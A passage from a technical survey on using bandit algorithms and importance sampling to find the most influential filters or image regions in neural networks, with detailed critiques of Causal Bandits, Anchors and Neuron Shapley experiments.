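The 990 weak filters have a gap of 0.10, so ruling out each one takes about 2,120 runs, a quarter of the 8,480 needed for each of the top ten. An ideal elimination algorithm that dropped each filter at exactly the right moment would therefore need about 2.2 million runs. Nearly all of these would go to the weak filters, because their number adds far more runs than the closeness of the runners-up does. H₂ has the same pattern. It is 10/0.05² = 4,000 for the ten strongest filters and 1,000/0.10² = 100,000 for the full thousand.

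That fourfold saving is partly an artefact of the calculation, which requires more accuracy than the experimenter needs. A weak filter's estimate can be badly off as long as it stays below the strongest filter's. Audibert and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where they show that an arm with gap Δ overtakes the best one after n runs each with probability at most exp(−nΔ²). Summing these bounds over the weaker filters shows that equal sampling needs only about 2,080 runs per filter, or 2.1 million in all. Elimination also needs fewer runs than before. One could test every filter 1,060 times and continue with only the top ten, up to 2,350 runs each, for a total of 1.1 million, which reduces the saving to a factor of two.

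The guarantee for successive rejects requires 11.3 million runs, more than any of these figures, mostly because the bound is loose. Audibert and colleagues simulated seven problems with 4 to 30 arms and a budget close to the sum of 1/Δᵢ², and successive rejects clearly beat equal sampling in all of them. The corresponding budget for the thousand filters would be about 100,000 runs. If the results carried over to so many arms, that budget would give a reasonable chance of finding the strongest filter, though not 95% confidence.

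### When the images run out

All these calculations assume an endless supply of new images, but the experimenter often has a fixed set. With 5,000 images, testing every filter on every image takes 5 million runs and gives the exact average effects on that set. The first calculation required 8,480 images per filter, more than the set contains. An adaptive search is only worthwhile if it takes fewer than 5 million runs.

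Standard bandit theory does not account for this limit because it treats each reward as a draw from an infinite population. *A Bandit Approach to Maximum Inner Product Search* (Liu, Wu and Mozafari, 2018) studies bandits whose rewards come from a finite list. If the algorithm never draws the same item twice, the margin of error shrinks faster than usual and reaches zero when the list runs out. An algorithm that would need u independent samples then needs approximately u / (1 + u/N) from a list of N items. With 5,000 images, the 8,480 runs fall to about 3,150 and the 2,120 to about 1,490.

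| Condition that the runs must meet | Equal sampling | Ideal elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate close enough, new image each time | 8.5 million | 2.2 million |
| Every estimate close enough, no repeats from 5,000 images | 3.1 million | 1.5 million |
| No filter overtakes the strongest, new image each time | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Exact effects on 5,000 images | 5.0 million | – |

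The limit also keeps the number of runs manageable when only a few units have effects close to the largest. If the nine runners-up had each had an effect of 0.09, separating them from the winner by independent sampling would have taken about 212,000 runs each. But after 5,000 runs on a unit, the experimenter has its exact effect on the set and can stop. The algorithm of Bagaria and colleagues does this by switching to exact evaluation of an arm when sampling it has taken as many runs as exact evaluation would. The ten finalists then take 50,000 runs in total, and the whole search still needs only about 1.5 million.

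Exact results on 5,000 images are only estimates for images in general. If two filters differ by 0.001 on those images, their order might reverse on another set, and more computation on the same images won't determine which ranks higher in general.

An adaptive search can use more evaluations than computing the exact answer would. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, searched for the five of an image classifier's 14 input features with the highest Shapley values. Adaptive selection reduced the average number of evaluations from 578,670 to 108,267, but 14 features have only 16,384 subsets, so evaluating each subset once would have given the exact answer with fewer evaluations. They chose small problems so that they could check their results against exact values. For the Shapley values of thousands of filters, sampling is the only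 option, so the case for a bandit is much stronger there than for leave-one-out effects on a modest set of images.

### Comparing filters on the same images

Some images are harder than others. If one filter happens to get difficult images and another gets easy ones, the first may look more important just because the network was struggling anyway. Testing both filters on the same images removes this source of error. The variance of the difference between two results is

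σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 Cov(i, j),

and the covariance is zero when the images are independent. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each filter, the variance is then 0.5. If the two filters' results on the same image have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.1, and a fifth as many images will do.

Baharav and Tse (2019), in *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving*, used this idea in a bandit algorithm that finds the point in a dataset with the smallest average distance to the others. The algorithm divides its budget equally among rounds. In each round it measures every surviving candidate against the same random sample of points, then drops the worse half. On gene-activity data from 20,000 cells, it needed an average of 2.4 distances per candidate and made no errors in 1,000 trials. An earlier bandit algorithm, which drew samples independently for each candidate, needed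 121 and was wrong 2% of the time. Exact computation takes 20,000. Pairing accounts for only part of the fiftyfold improvement over the earlier algorithm, since the two also differ in how they choose candidates. Baharav and Tse calculate from their theory that pairing contributes a factor of 6.6 on this dataset, although they note that the theory leaves out some of the benefit.

Halving suits neural networks because it searches a thousand filters in ten rounds instead of 999 phases, and the experimenter can run large batches of images through the network in each round.

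The gain from pairing may be smaller for filters than for distances, because experimenters usually get part of it already by subtracting the intact network's output on the same image. This removes most of the effect of the image's difficulty, and the intact runs take only 5,000 passes, which all the filters share. When the metric is accuracy, subtraction alone can cut the noise a great deal. If ablating a filter changes whether the answer is right on 4% of images, the variance of the change is at most 0.04, compared with the 0.25 assumed above. Pairing then helps further only if the filters tend to matter on the same images. For Shapley values, pairing also means testing units against the same set of ablated units, which Kolpaczki and colleagues found reduced the error in picking the top features.

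### When a bandit is worth using

Equal sampling gives every arm as many runs as the smallest gap requires, so the total number of runs is proportional to K divided by the square of that gap. An adaptive search can reduce the total to roughly the sum of 1/Δᵢ². The ratio of these two totals is the largest reduction adaptivity can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors. In the thousand-filter example, the ratio is 400,000 to 103,000, or about four. With runners-up at 0.09, it would be about 50, ignoring the limited supply of images. A bandit helps most when a few strong units are close to one another and many weak ones are far behind.

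The number of samples needed depends as much on the question as on the network. Suppose the experimenter with the original thousand filters wants the top ten instead of the single best. Each weak filter must then be distinguished from one with an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.10. The gap is 0.05 for 999 of the 1,000 filters, so adaptive sampling saves almost nothing. No amount of sampling can identify the top five, because the cutoff falls among nine filters with identical effects. The sensible remedy is to set a tolerance and accept any filter whose effect is within, say, 0.01 of the cutoff.

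Adaptive algorithms are also a bad fit for networks with many near-ties, for the same reason. They keep most of their candidates until late and end up sampling them almost equally. In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) rank the input features of a dataset by repeatedly discarding the weaker half. They could prove only a modest advantage, which is that their adaptive method has a higher probability of a correct ranking than the non-adaptive version for the same order of total computation.

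Fewer runs don't always take less time. Bagaria and colleagues cut the number of distance computations in one task by a factor of more than 100, but their unoptimized program ran only about twice as fast. This overhead matters less for large networks, because a forward pass takes far more computation than the bandit algorithm's bookkeeping. However, an algorithm that chooses a new intervention after every image would still make poor use of hardware designed for large batches.

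The strongest alternative to a bandit may be to screen the filters with gradients first. Gradient attribution can score all 1,000 filters on all 5,000 images with 5,000 forward and backward passes. If the strongest filter reliably appeared among the top 50 scores, testing those 50 exactly would take 250,000 runs, about a sixth of what ideal elimination needs on the same images. A bandit could then reduce the number of runs in the second step, but it would search only 50 filters instead of 1,000, and most of the reduction would already have come from the gradient screen.

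## Reusing runs across interventions: importance sampling and the Inception-v3 experiment

In the calculations for a thousand filters, each run counted toward a single arm, so a run that ablated one filter contributed nothing to the estimates for the other 999. But interventions often overlap. Two random plans for silencing filters will sometimes silence the same ones, so a run under either plan is evidence about both. If the overlap is large enough, an algorithm that uses it can compare more interventions than it could by testing each one separately with the same number of runs.

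### Causal bandits

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) illustrates the idea with a farmer who wants to find the single change that would most improve her harvest. The harvest depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of these, for example with heat lamps or irrigation, and the weather sets the others. She also sees the values of the factors she left alone, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm would record only her intervention and the harvest. If the soil happened to be wet in a season when she did nothing, that season's harvest is evidence about irrigation.

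The inference works here because the factors vary independently and each affects the harvest directly, so soil that is wet by chance has the same effect as soil that was deliberately watered. With N factors, each either high or low, there are 2N ways to fix one of them. The algorithm uses half its rounds to observe without intervening, which gives good estimates for every setting that occurs often. It uses the other half to test the settings that rarely occur naturally.

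The difficulty of the problem depends on m, the smallest τ for which at most τ factors have a setting with probability below 1/τ. With N factors, m is 2 if every factor is high half the time, whatever the value of N, and m is N if every factor is always low. After T rounds, the expected shortfall of the chosen intervention relative to the best one, called simple regret, is on the order of √(m/T), apart from a logarithmic factor. An algorithm that ignores the other factors cannot guarantee regret below the order of √(N/T).

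In a general causal graph, a factor's natural value may be correlated with other causes of the reward, and then the farmer's shortcut fails. Lattimore and colleagues therefore assume that the experimenter already knows how each intervention changes the distribution of the reward's direct causes. Their algorithm reweights every run to estimate all the interventions at once. It decides in advance how often to perform each one and ignores the rewards until the end. In their simulations, successive rejects did better when m was close to N, because it used the rewards to concentrate on promising interventions. They suggested dividing the budget into phases and dropping weak interventions along the way.

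Sen and colleagues took that step in a paper at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. The preprint *Causal Best Intervention Identification via Importance Sampling* (Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2017) contains the proofs and further details.

### Reweighting a run

The method applies to soft interventions on one variable V in a causal graph. Each of the K arms is a known probability distribution P_k(V | parents of V). The reward Y is downstream of V and takes values between 0 and 1, and the mechanism between V and Y can be completely unknown. Each run records Y, V and V's parents.

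The arms differ only in how they set V. Once V has a value, the rest of the system responds to it in the same way under every arm. The average reward under arm k is therefore equal to a weighted average under arm j:

E_k[Y] = E_j[ Y · P_k(V | parents) / P_j(V | parents) ].

Suppose V is a switch that leaves one filter on or turns it off. Arm j leaves it on in 20% of runs and arm k in 80%. The experimenter can estimate the average score under arm k from arm j's runs alone by weighting each run. A run with the filter on gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a run with the filter off gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the network's average score is 0.9 with the filter and 0.4 without it, the unweighted average under arm j is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the average under arm k.

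The method becomes unreliable when arm k often produces values that arm j rarely does. If arm j left the filter on in only one run in 1,000, each of those runs would have a weight of 800, and an estimate from 1,000 runs would depend mostly on about one of them. There is a 37% chance that no such run occurs and the estimate is about 0.08 instead of 0.8. With two such runs, it is about 1.5.

Sen and colleagues limit the damage by clipping, which here means counting a run as zero if its weight exceeds a threshold η. This makes the estimate too low on average. Because the reward is at most 1, the bias is no larger than the probability, under arm k, of a value whose weight exceeds η. They choose η to keep that probability below ε/2, where ε is a chosen tolerance. Every remaining term is at most η, so after t runs the random error exceeds δ with probability at most

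2 · exp( −δ²t / (2η²) ).

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the clipping threshold. In addition to clipping, *Contextual Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (2018) uses a median of means. This method splits the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so that a few extreme weights cannot dominate the estimate.

### A distance between interventions

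The right threshold depends on how different the two arms are. Sen and colleagues measure this with a quantity that simplifies to

M_kj = ln E_k[ exp( P_k(V | parents) / P_j(V | parents) ) ].

M is 1 when the two arms are identical, since every weight is then 1, and it is close to the largest weight when that weight is far larger than the others. In the filter example, M is 3.8 when arm j leaves the filter on in 20% of runs and about 800 when it does so in 0.1%. Taking the exponential makes M depend heavily on rare, large weights, which cause the trouble. It also bounds the bias directly, because the probability under arm k of a weight above η is at most exp(M_kj − η).

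The estimate for arm k pools the runs from all arms. A run from arm j counts in proportion to 1/M_kj, and the algorithm clips its weight at 2 ln(2/ε) M_kj. With τ_j runs from arm j, the estimate is

Ŷ_k = (1/Z_k) · Σ_j Σ_s (1/M_kj) · Y_s · w_s, where Z_k = Σ_j τ_j / M_kj.

The inner sum is over the runs s from arm j, and w_s is the clipped weight. The estimate's precision depends on Z_k divided by the total number of runs. The number of runs required for the guarantee grows with M², so if all the runs come from an arm with M = 3.8, it is about 14 times what it would be if they came from arm k.

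### Dividing the runs and dropping arms

In each phase, the algorithm chooses what fraction ν_j of the runs to give to each arm. It maximizes the precision of the least precise estimate among the arms still in contention:

maximize, over ν, the minimum over surviving k of Σ_j ν_j / M_kj.

The fractions must be non-negative and sum to 1. Arms can also have costs c_j, with a limit B on Σ_j c_j ν_j. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Unlike an ordinary elimination algorithm, which never samples a rejected arm again, this one can give a rejected arm many runs, because a poor intervention may still produce values of V that are informative about the remaining arms.

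At the end of phase ℓ, the algorithm drops every arm whose estimate trails the highest by more than 5/2^ℓ. This margin is 2.5 in the first phase, 1.25 in the second and 0.625 in the third. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first two phases normally drop nothing. Unlike successive rejects, this rule can remove hundreds of arms at once or none. The tolerance ε halves in each phase, which reduces the clipping bias as the arms being compared get closer in reward.

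Sen and colleagues tested two versions. One uses only runs from the current phase, which keeps the estimates independent of earlier rejections and makes the proof possible. The other reuses runs from all phases and did best in their experiments, but they only conjectured that its guarantee is better and did not prove it.

### The effective variance

For the first version, the probability of choosing the wrong arm is at most

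2K² · log₂(20/Δ) · exp( −T / (2 · L · H) ),

where T is the budget, Δ is the smallest gap, L grows very slowly with the budget, and

H = the maximum over inferior arms k of log₂(10/Δ_k)³ · (10 σ_k / Δ_k)².

Here σ_k is the reciprocal of the linear program's maximum when the remaining arms are those with gaps up to roughly twice Δ_k. Apart from constants and logarithms, the effective variance σ² takes the place of i, the number of remaining arms, in the bound for successive rejects.

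The replacement improves the bound only when M is below roughly the square root of the number of arms. With 100 surviving arms and M = 5 between every pair, σ² is about 23, which is better than 100, but with M = 12 it is about 117. If the arms do not overlap at all, σ² is 10,000, even though testing them separately would give a factor of only 100. The new bound is also too loose to guide small experiments. With the 2,500 runs of the image experiment below, it applies only if every other arm is at least 0.2 below the best, and even then it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

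Later theory shows more precisely what overlap is worth. Shahverdikondori, Rezaeimoghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback*, study the fixed-confidence version, in which the reward depends on the arm only through an observed variable with finitely many values. For a rival i with gap Δᵢ, the number of runs needed is proportional to

(2/Δᵢ²) · Σ_v (P_best(v) − Pᵢ(v))² / f(v),

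where f(v) is how often the value v occurs in the runs. Values that both arms produce equally often drop out of the sum. What matters is seeing the values on which the arms differ, whichever arm produced them. Shahverdikondori and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this limit as the permitted error probability approaches zero. It begins by collecting at least one run for every value of the variable, which is practical only if there are few values.

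### A test on proteins

In the test on the fitted model of protein interactions, the 15 arms were different distributions for one protein, and the reward was the level of another. Sen and colleagues let the algorithms sample one default arm freely but limited the other 14 to √T runs in total, where T is the budget. With a budget of 10,000 runs, for example, the 14 arms would share 100.

In the harder of two versions of the experiment, M relative to the default arm was above 400 for many arms, and the smallest gap was 0.01. With small budgets, the version of the algorithm that reuses all runs improved simple regret by more than 65% over both successive rejects and an adapted form of Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm. The restriction strongly favours reuse, since successive rejects would have only about seven runs for each restricted arm in the example above. The restriction is realistic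 when new interventions are expensive, as in biology, but less so in a neural network, where one ablation usually takes about as much compute as another.

Separate simulations suggest that the adaptive parts matter most when overlap is small and the arms are close in value. The new algorithm clearly did best in that setting, but the older method with fixed clipping did almost as well when the overlap and the gaps between arms were large.

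### Forty-three pieces of a photograph

The image experiment used Inception-v3 and a single photograph, which the network labelled with drums, tiger cat and sunglasses among its top labels. Sen and colleagues divided the photograph into 43 superpixels, or patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. Each arm was a probability distribution over these patches. To test an arm, they drew five patches from it with replacement, blurred the rest of the photograph and ran the result through the network. The reward was 1 if a chosen label, such as drums, was among the network's top ten, and 0 otherwise. A distribution explains the label well if the label usually stays in the top ten for images made this way.

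The experiment used 3,000 candidate distributions, each covering 10 patches. Some covered patches chosen at random, and others covered patches along a random walk between neighbours, which tended to form a connected region. None of these choices depended on what the photograph showed.

The algorithm took all 2,500 runs from 200 distributions chosen uniformly at random from all possible distributions over the 43 patches, and none from the 3,000 candidate distributions. It then used importance sampling to estimate the candidates' success rates from those runs. Testing each candidate directly even ten times would have taken 30,000 runs.

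The experiment changes only the input, not the hidden units, so it can show which parts of a photograph are enough to produce a label but not which filters produce it. The evidence is one picture for each of the three labels, with the patches highlighted according to the winning distribution. The drums stand out in one and the sunglasses in another. Sen and colleagues report no success rate for the winning distributions and don't compare their method with another method of explanation. They could easily have measured the success rate to within about five percentage points by drawing 400 new images from each winning distribution.

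### How many runs were relevant

A candidate gives zero probability to every patch outside its ten. A run that shows even one other patch therefore gets a weight of zero, and only runs in which all five draws fall within the ten patches can contribute to the estimate. If the sampled distributions are uniform over all possible distributions, the expected number of such runs is

2,500 × (10 · 11 · 12 · 13 · 14) / (43 · 44 · 45 · 46 · 47) ≈ 3.3.

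The first draw is one of the ten patches with probability 10/43. The later factors are larger because a distribution that has already produced a patch from the set is more likely to give the set extra weight. Drawing all patches with equal probability would have given only 1.7 relevant runs.

Three results of 0 or 1 are far too few to measure a success rate, let alone to find the best of 3,000 candidates. If the 200 distributions shared the budget equally, about 120 candidates (4%) would have no relevant run. If every candidate had a true success rate of 50%, several hundred would still have perfect records by luck. The estimator adds more error because it divides by a total based on all the runs, relevant or not. A candidate with six relevant runs can therefore score about twice as high as one with three, even if all nine runs succeeded.

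The algorithm can improve on these averages only to a limited extent by favouring sampled distributions that overlap with the surviving candidates. For a given candidate, the best-matched of the 200 distributions would typically put about 42% of its probability on the ten patches. All five draws would then fall within the set in about 1.3% of runs (0.42⁵). Even if the whole budget went to that distribution, only about 33 runs would be relevant to the candidate. M is at least 1 divided by the fraction of relevant runs, so it would be at least 77 here. This exceeds the square root of 3,000, which is about 55, so the bound gives reuse no advantage in this experiment.

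The pictures may still be right. If one patch of drum is enough to keep the label, any candidate that gives that patch a high probability will do well, and the algorithm needs to find only one such candidate. The runs contain much more evidence about single patches than about sets of ten. Under the same assumption, each patch appears in 5/47 of the runs, or about 266 of the 2,500. An experimenter could find the drums more simply by comparing the label's frequency in those runs with its frequency in the rest. The experiment demonstrates that one can estimate interventions without performing them, but it does not show that the chosen distribution was the best of the 3,000, or close to it.

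### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, also use best-arm identification to find parts of an input that are enough for a prediction, but they test each candidate directly. An anchor is a rule, such as "these four patches are present", under which the model's prediction stays the same in at least 95% of altered inputs. Each candidate rule is an arm, and the algorithm samples it by keeping the patches in the rule, replacing the rest of the image and checking whether the label stays the same. Every run counts toward the estimate for its own rule and no other.

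The search starts with one-patch rules, keeps the ten best and extends each by another patch, which avoids listing thousands of candidates in advance. At every step it samples the current leader and its strongest challenger until their confidence intervals overlap by no more than 0.1. Among the rules that pass the 95% test, it chooses the one that applies to the most inputs. The confidence guarantee covers only the choice at each step, so the search as a whole can still miss a good combination if none of its smaller parts looked promising.

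Ribeiro and colleagues also applied this to Inception-v3, with a photograph of a beagle. They kept the patches in the anchor, which were several parts of the dog, and covered the rest with parts of other photographs instead of blurring them. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the dog parts appeared under water or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues called these images unrealistic and cautioned against using such replacements to compare explanations across images. The choice of replacement matters here for the same reason as in ablation.

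They also tested whether the explanations help people by asking 26 students who had studied machine learning to predict what a model would do on new cases, with the option not to answer. After the students saw one anchor, 93% to 100% of their predictions were correct, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs, 58% to 98% were correct. But the students answered only 25% to 43% of the cases with anchors, compared with 54% to 89% with LIME, so part of the advantage came from knowing when not to guess. The tasks used tables of data and questions about pictures, so the results are good evidence for rules as a form of explanation but not for anchors on image classifiers.

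### From patches to filters

Sen and colleagues describe two extensions that could allow importance sampling inside a network, but test neither on hidden units. The more general one reweights runs at a directed cut, a set of variables that every path from the interventions to the output passes through. In a network without connections that skip layers, each layer is a cut. Two interventions that look very different where the experimenter makes them may produce similar activity several layers later, and weights computed there would be smaller. But the experimenter has to know the distribution of activity at the cut under each intervention.

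That requirement is hard to meet in a trained network. For a fixed image, each ablation produces one exact set of activity values, and two ablations almost never produce the same set, so there is no overlap for reweighting to use. Averaging over many images gives a distribution, but it covers thousands of continuous values, and estimating it would take more runs than reweighting could save. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori et al., 2026) gives an algorithm that learns the unknown distributions as it runs, but it requires an intermediate variable with finitely many values. An experimenter could meet that condition by sorting a layer's activity into ten clusters, but the output would still depend on details that the clusters leave out, which would bias the estimates.

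The other extension allows interventions on several variables at once, and it suits hidden units better. Let V be a mask, a list of which filters are on and which are ablated. An arm is then a random rule for generating masks. The experimenter writes this rule and so knows the probabilities exactly. In biology or advertising, the assumption that an arm's probabilities are known is the hardest to defend.

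Reuse works very well when each arm treats only one filter differently from the sampled runs. Suppose every run ablates each of 1,000 filters independently with 10% probability. Arm i always ablates filter i and still ablates each of the others with 10% probability. The other 999 filters cancel out of the probability ratio, so a run has a weight of 10 if filter i is ablated and 0 otherwise. With 5,000 runs, each filter has about 500 relevant runs, whereas testing filters one at a time would give each only five. This is the farmer's problem with 1,000 factors. The measured effects are averages over networks that lack about 100 other filters, so they are not leave-one-out effects, and the other ablations add noise.

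When the arms differ in many filters, the weights for those filters multiply together. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation takes about exp(D) samples in a fairly general setting, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the distribution of interest. For independent draws, the divergences add up, so the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of draws. If runs that sample uniformly from 43 patches are reused to estimate the result of sampling uniformly from 10 of them, each draw multiplies the required number by 4.3, which gives about 1,470 samples for five draws and more than two million for ten.

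The number of samples needed also grows quickly for masks. Suppose the runs ablate each filter with probability 50%, and the candidate rule ablates each with probability 10% or 90%. The estimate takes about 40 samples if the candidate specifies 10 filters, about 1,600 if it specifies 20, and nearly 100 million if it specifies 50. Adaptive allocation cannot remove this growth if none of the available sampling rules is close to the candidate.

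Recommender systems have the same problem when they choose a slate, a list with one item in each position. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) describes the variance of weights for whole slates as exponential. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) avoids this by assuming that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the positions, which makes the estimation a linear regression. If the positions are independent, the product of the ratios is replaced by 1 plus the sum of each ratio's excess over 1. For five draws with a ratio of 4.3 each, the largest weight falls from 1,470 to 17.5. However, the estimate is wrong when contributions depend on one another, as they do for a filter that matters only when its backup is missing.

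## Searching a classifier's filters with a bandit: Neuron Shapley

Sen and colleagues searched over pieces of a photograph, whereas in 2020 Ghorbani and Zou used a bandit to search over a network's filters, treating each filter as an arm. Their method, Neuron Shapley, looks for the k filters with the highest Shapley values. A filter's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which filters could join the network. The main experiment used Inception-v3, with overall accuracy as the output metric and k = 100.

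### One random order at a time

Each round starts with the intact network, a random batch of 128 images and a random order of the filters. The algorithm removes the filters in that order, fixing each one at its mean output, and measures accuracy on the batch after every removal. If removing a filter lowers accuracy from 71.1% to 70.3%, that filter's sample for the round is a drop of 0.8 points, or one image out of 128. Filters stay removed until the round ends, so the algorithm tests each one in a network that lacks the filters before it. The accuracy after one removal is also the baseline for the next, so a round produces one sample for each evaluation.

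A round ends early if accuracy falls below a floor, and every filter not yet tested gets a drop of zero for that round. Ghorbani and Zou give the floor for Inception-v3 as 20% in one place and 10% in another. They also tested SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, which they trained to classify faces by gender. The floor there was 60%, about the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

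After each round, the algorithm updates the mean and variance of each filter's drops and computes a confidence interval. It then takes the k-th largest mean as the cutoff. A filter stays active if the cutoff lies inside its interval, more than a small tolerance ε from each end, because the filter could belong on either side of the cutoff. The algorithm stops testing the other filters, which are clearly in the top k or clearly outside it, but a filter can become active again if the cutoff moves. The search ends when no filter is active.

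Skipping a filter doesn't always avoid a network evaluation. To test an active filter, the algorithm needs the accuracy just before and just after removing it, and it already has the "before" value only if it also tested the previous filter. With 10% of the filters active and scattered at random through the order, it has to evaluate the network at about 19% of the positions.

The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. After t samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

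|φᵢ − mean| ≤ √( 2 · ln(2/δ) · Var / t ) + (7R/3) · ln(2/δ) / (t − 1),

where φᵢ is the filter's true score, Var is the measured variance of its drops and R is the width of the range in which a drop can lie. The square root is small for a filter whose drops hardly vary, which describes most filters. The range term takes no account of the variance. It allows for rare, large drops that have not yet turned up in the sample.

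### What the floor does to the score

Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 at random, 100 times, and found that losing about 10% of them was enough to break the network. Most rounds therefore ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, and they gave the remaining 15,700 or so filters a zero without testing them, which saved more than nine-tenths of the runs.

It also changes what the score measures. A true Shapley value puts much of its weight on a filter's effect in networks with most of their units missing, and the floor counts the effect in nearly all of those networks as zero. The score is then roughly the filter's average effect in a network that lacks up to 9% of its filters, divided by about 11, because a filter comes up before the floor in only about one round in 11.

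That may be a better guide to the working network, but it gives backups much less credit. In the earlier three-unit example, the output needed C and at least one of A and B, and A's Shapley value was a quarter of C's. If those units were part of a large network that broke after losing 9% of its units, the floor would reduce A's score to about 4% of C's. This is because A matters only when B is already gone, and in a lightly damaged network B is usually still there. Credit for backups is one of the main reasons to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out effects, so the floor removes much of the method's advantage.

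### A few filters that the network cannot do without

Removing the top 10 filters of Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 38% on 25,000 images that the search had not used. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

But the random control is weak. On average, only 0.12 of 20 filters drawn at random from 17,216 will be in the top 100. The top 100 also tended to lie in the early layers, which have few filters and feed everything later in the network. Inception-v3's first layer has only 32. A better control would remove random filters from the same layers, to show whether the search had found especially important filters or just layers with few filters. Ghorbani and Zou don't report one. They did compare their ranking with leave-one-out effects and with two measures based on the size of a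 filter's weights or responses. Theirs was better overall, but the comparison covered four individual classes, not accuracy across all classes.

Ghorbani and Zou trained a second copy of SqueezeNet with 50% dropout to test whether the network depended on so few filters because its original training had not encouraged backups. Removing the top 30 filters still ruined the copy, although it could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, without much damage. Its Shapley values were closer to zero than the original's, and it was slightly less accurate, at 95% instead of 98%.

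### The comparison with conductance

Ghorbani and Zou mainly compared Neuron Shapley with neuron conductance, a gradient method that adds up derivatives as the input changes in steps from a blank image to the real one. They ran both methods on four tasks.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before Inception-v3 falls to about chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Accuracy on the carousel class without its top 10 filters, and without its top 20 | 20%, 8% | 64%, 40% |
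| SqueezeNet's accuracy on a balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Inception-v3's accuracy on normal images after removing enough filters to stop an attack with altered images (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

Neuron Shapley did better in every test and removed fewer filters in the last two. This was partly expected, because it chooses filters by the same procedure the tests use, fixing them at their mean and measuring the metric, while conductance estimates something else. Conductance also had only 100 images for the overall ranking on Inception-v3, whereas Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000. The number of images can't fully explain the results, though, because both methods used the same 25 images for the carousel class and the difference there was large.

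On a cluster of 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours to rank the filters of Inception-v3 and conductance took 19. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the two methods need about the same amount of computation. That conclusion depends on their computing conductance separately for each filter. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every filter at once, so 100 images and 50 steps per image should need only about 5,000 forward and backward passes for the whole network. An efficient program would have finished in a small fraction of the 19 hours.

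### What the search cost

Ghorbani and Zou report that the Inception-v3 search took about 45 million forward passes, based on 3,000 rounds of at most 1,500 removals, but 3,000 × 1,500 is 4.5 million. The running time also fits the smaller number better. Each pass handles 128 images, so 4.5 million passes would process 576 million images, counting repeats, or about 76 a second on each machine. Forty-five million passes would have required about 760 a second on each machine, which is implausibly fast for a network of this size on 12 processor cores.

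Even by the corrected figure, Neuron Shapley used a third more computation than an exhaustive search for leave-one-out effects, which would take about 430 million image runs. Since it saved no runs on this network, the case for using it here has to be that it gives a better score.

The multiplication also assumes an evaluation after every removal up to the floor. It therefore accounts for the evaluations saved by stopping rounds early, but not for those the bandit saves by skipping filters.

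### What the bandit saved

Ghorbani and Zou compared the bandit on SqueezeNet with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which keeps testing every filter until all the intervals are narrow enough. Plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. With the bandit, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, and only those close to the cutoff needed many more. On average, the bandit used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.988.

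The range term explains most of these numbers. With δ = 0.05, this term alone takes about 86,000 samples to shrink to the tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter that has no effect. A filter whose score is 0.001 from the cutoff can drop out after about 7,800 samples. When the range term dominates, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/gap instead of the usual 1/gap².

Ghorbani and Zou describe the saving as an elevenfold reduction in forward passes, but because isolated filters take two evaluations each, the true reduction could be closer to sixfold. With an average of roughly 9,000 samples per filter, unevenly divided, the bandit search nearly reproduces the ranking from 100,000 (correlation 0.988). The paper doesn't compare this with plain sampling stopped at 9,000 per filter, which might have done as well. If so, most of the saving would come from accepting less precision, not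 from choosing samples adaptively.

### What the guarantee covers

For Inception-v3, the guarantee does not hold as described. With δ = 0.1, the range term after 3,000 samples is

(7/3) × ln(20) / 2,999 ≈ 0.0023,

or 23 times the tolerance of 0.0001. Ghorbani and Zou also give δ as 0.05, which would make it 0.0029. The filter at the cutoff is always at distance zero from the k-th largest mean, so it stays active until its own margin of error is below the tolerance. That takes at least 70,000 samples, and a round provides at most one. Perhaps the misprint is in the number of rounds and there were really 30,000. The range term would then be 0.00023, still more than twice the tolerance. Either way, the search cannot have ended by the printed rule.

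After 3,000 rounds, the algorithm can rule out a filter only if its mean differs from the 100th filter's by at least 0.0022. Few filters are likely to be that far away. With a floor of 20%, the drops in a round add up to about 0.54, so the average score over 17,216 filters is about 0.00003. The algorithm could therefore rule out a filter with a score near zero only if the 100th filter scored at least 0.0022.

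The removal results suggest that it scored less. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy by 36 points, an average of 3.6 points each. If each one caused a 3.6-point drop whenever it came up before the floor, which happens in about one round in 11, its score would be about 0.003. The 100th filter is presumably much weaker. On this rough estimate, the bound could at best separate a handful of the strongest filters from the rest. It could not separate the 100th filter from the 1,000th, and the bandit would have had almost nothing to skip.

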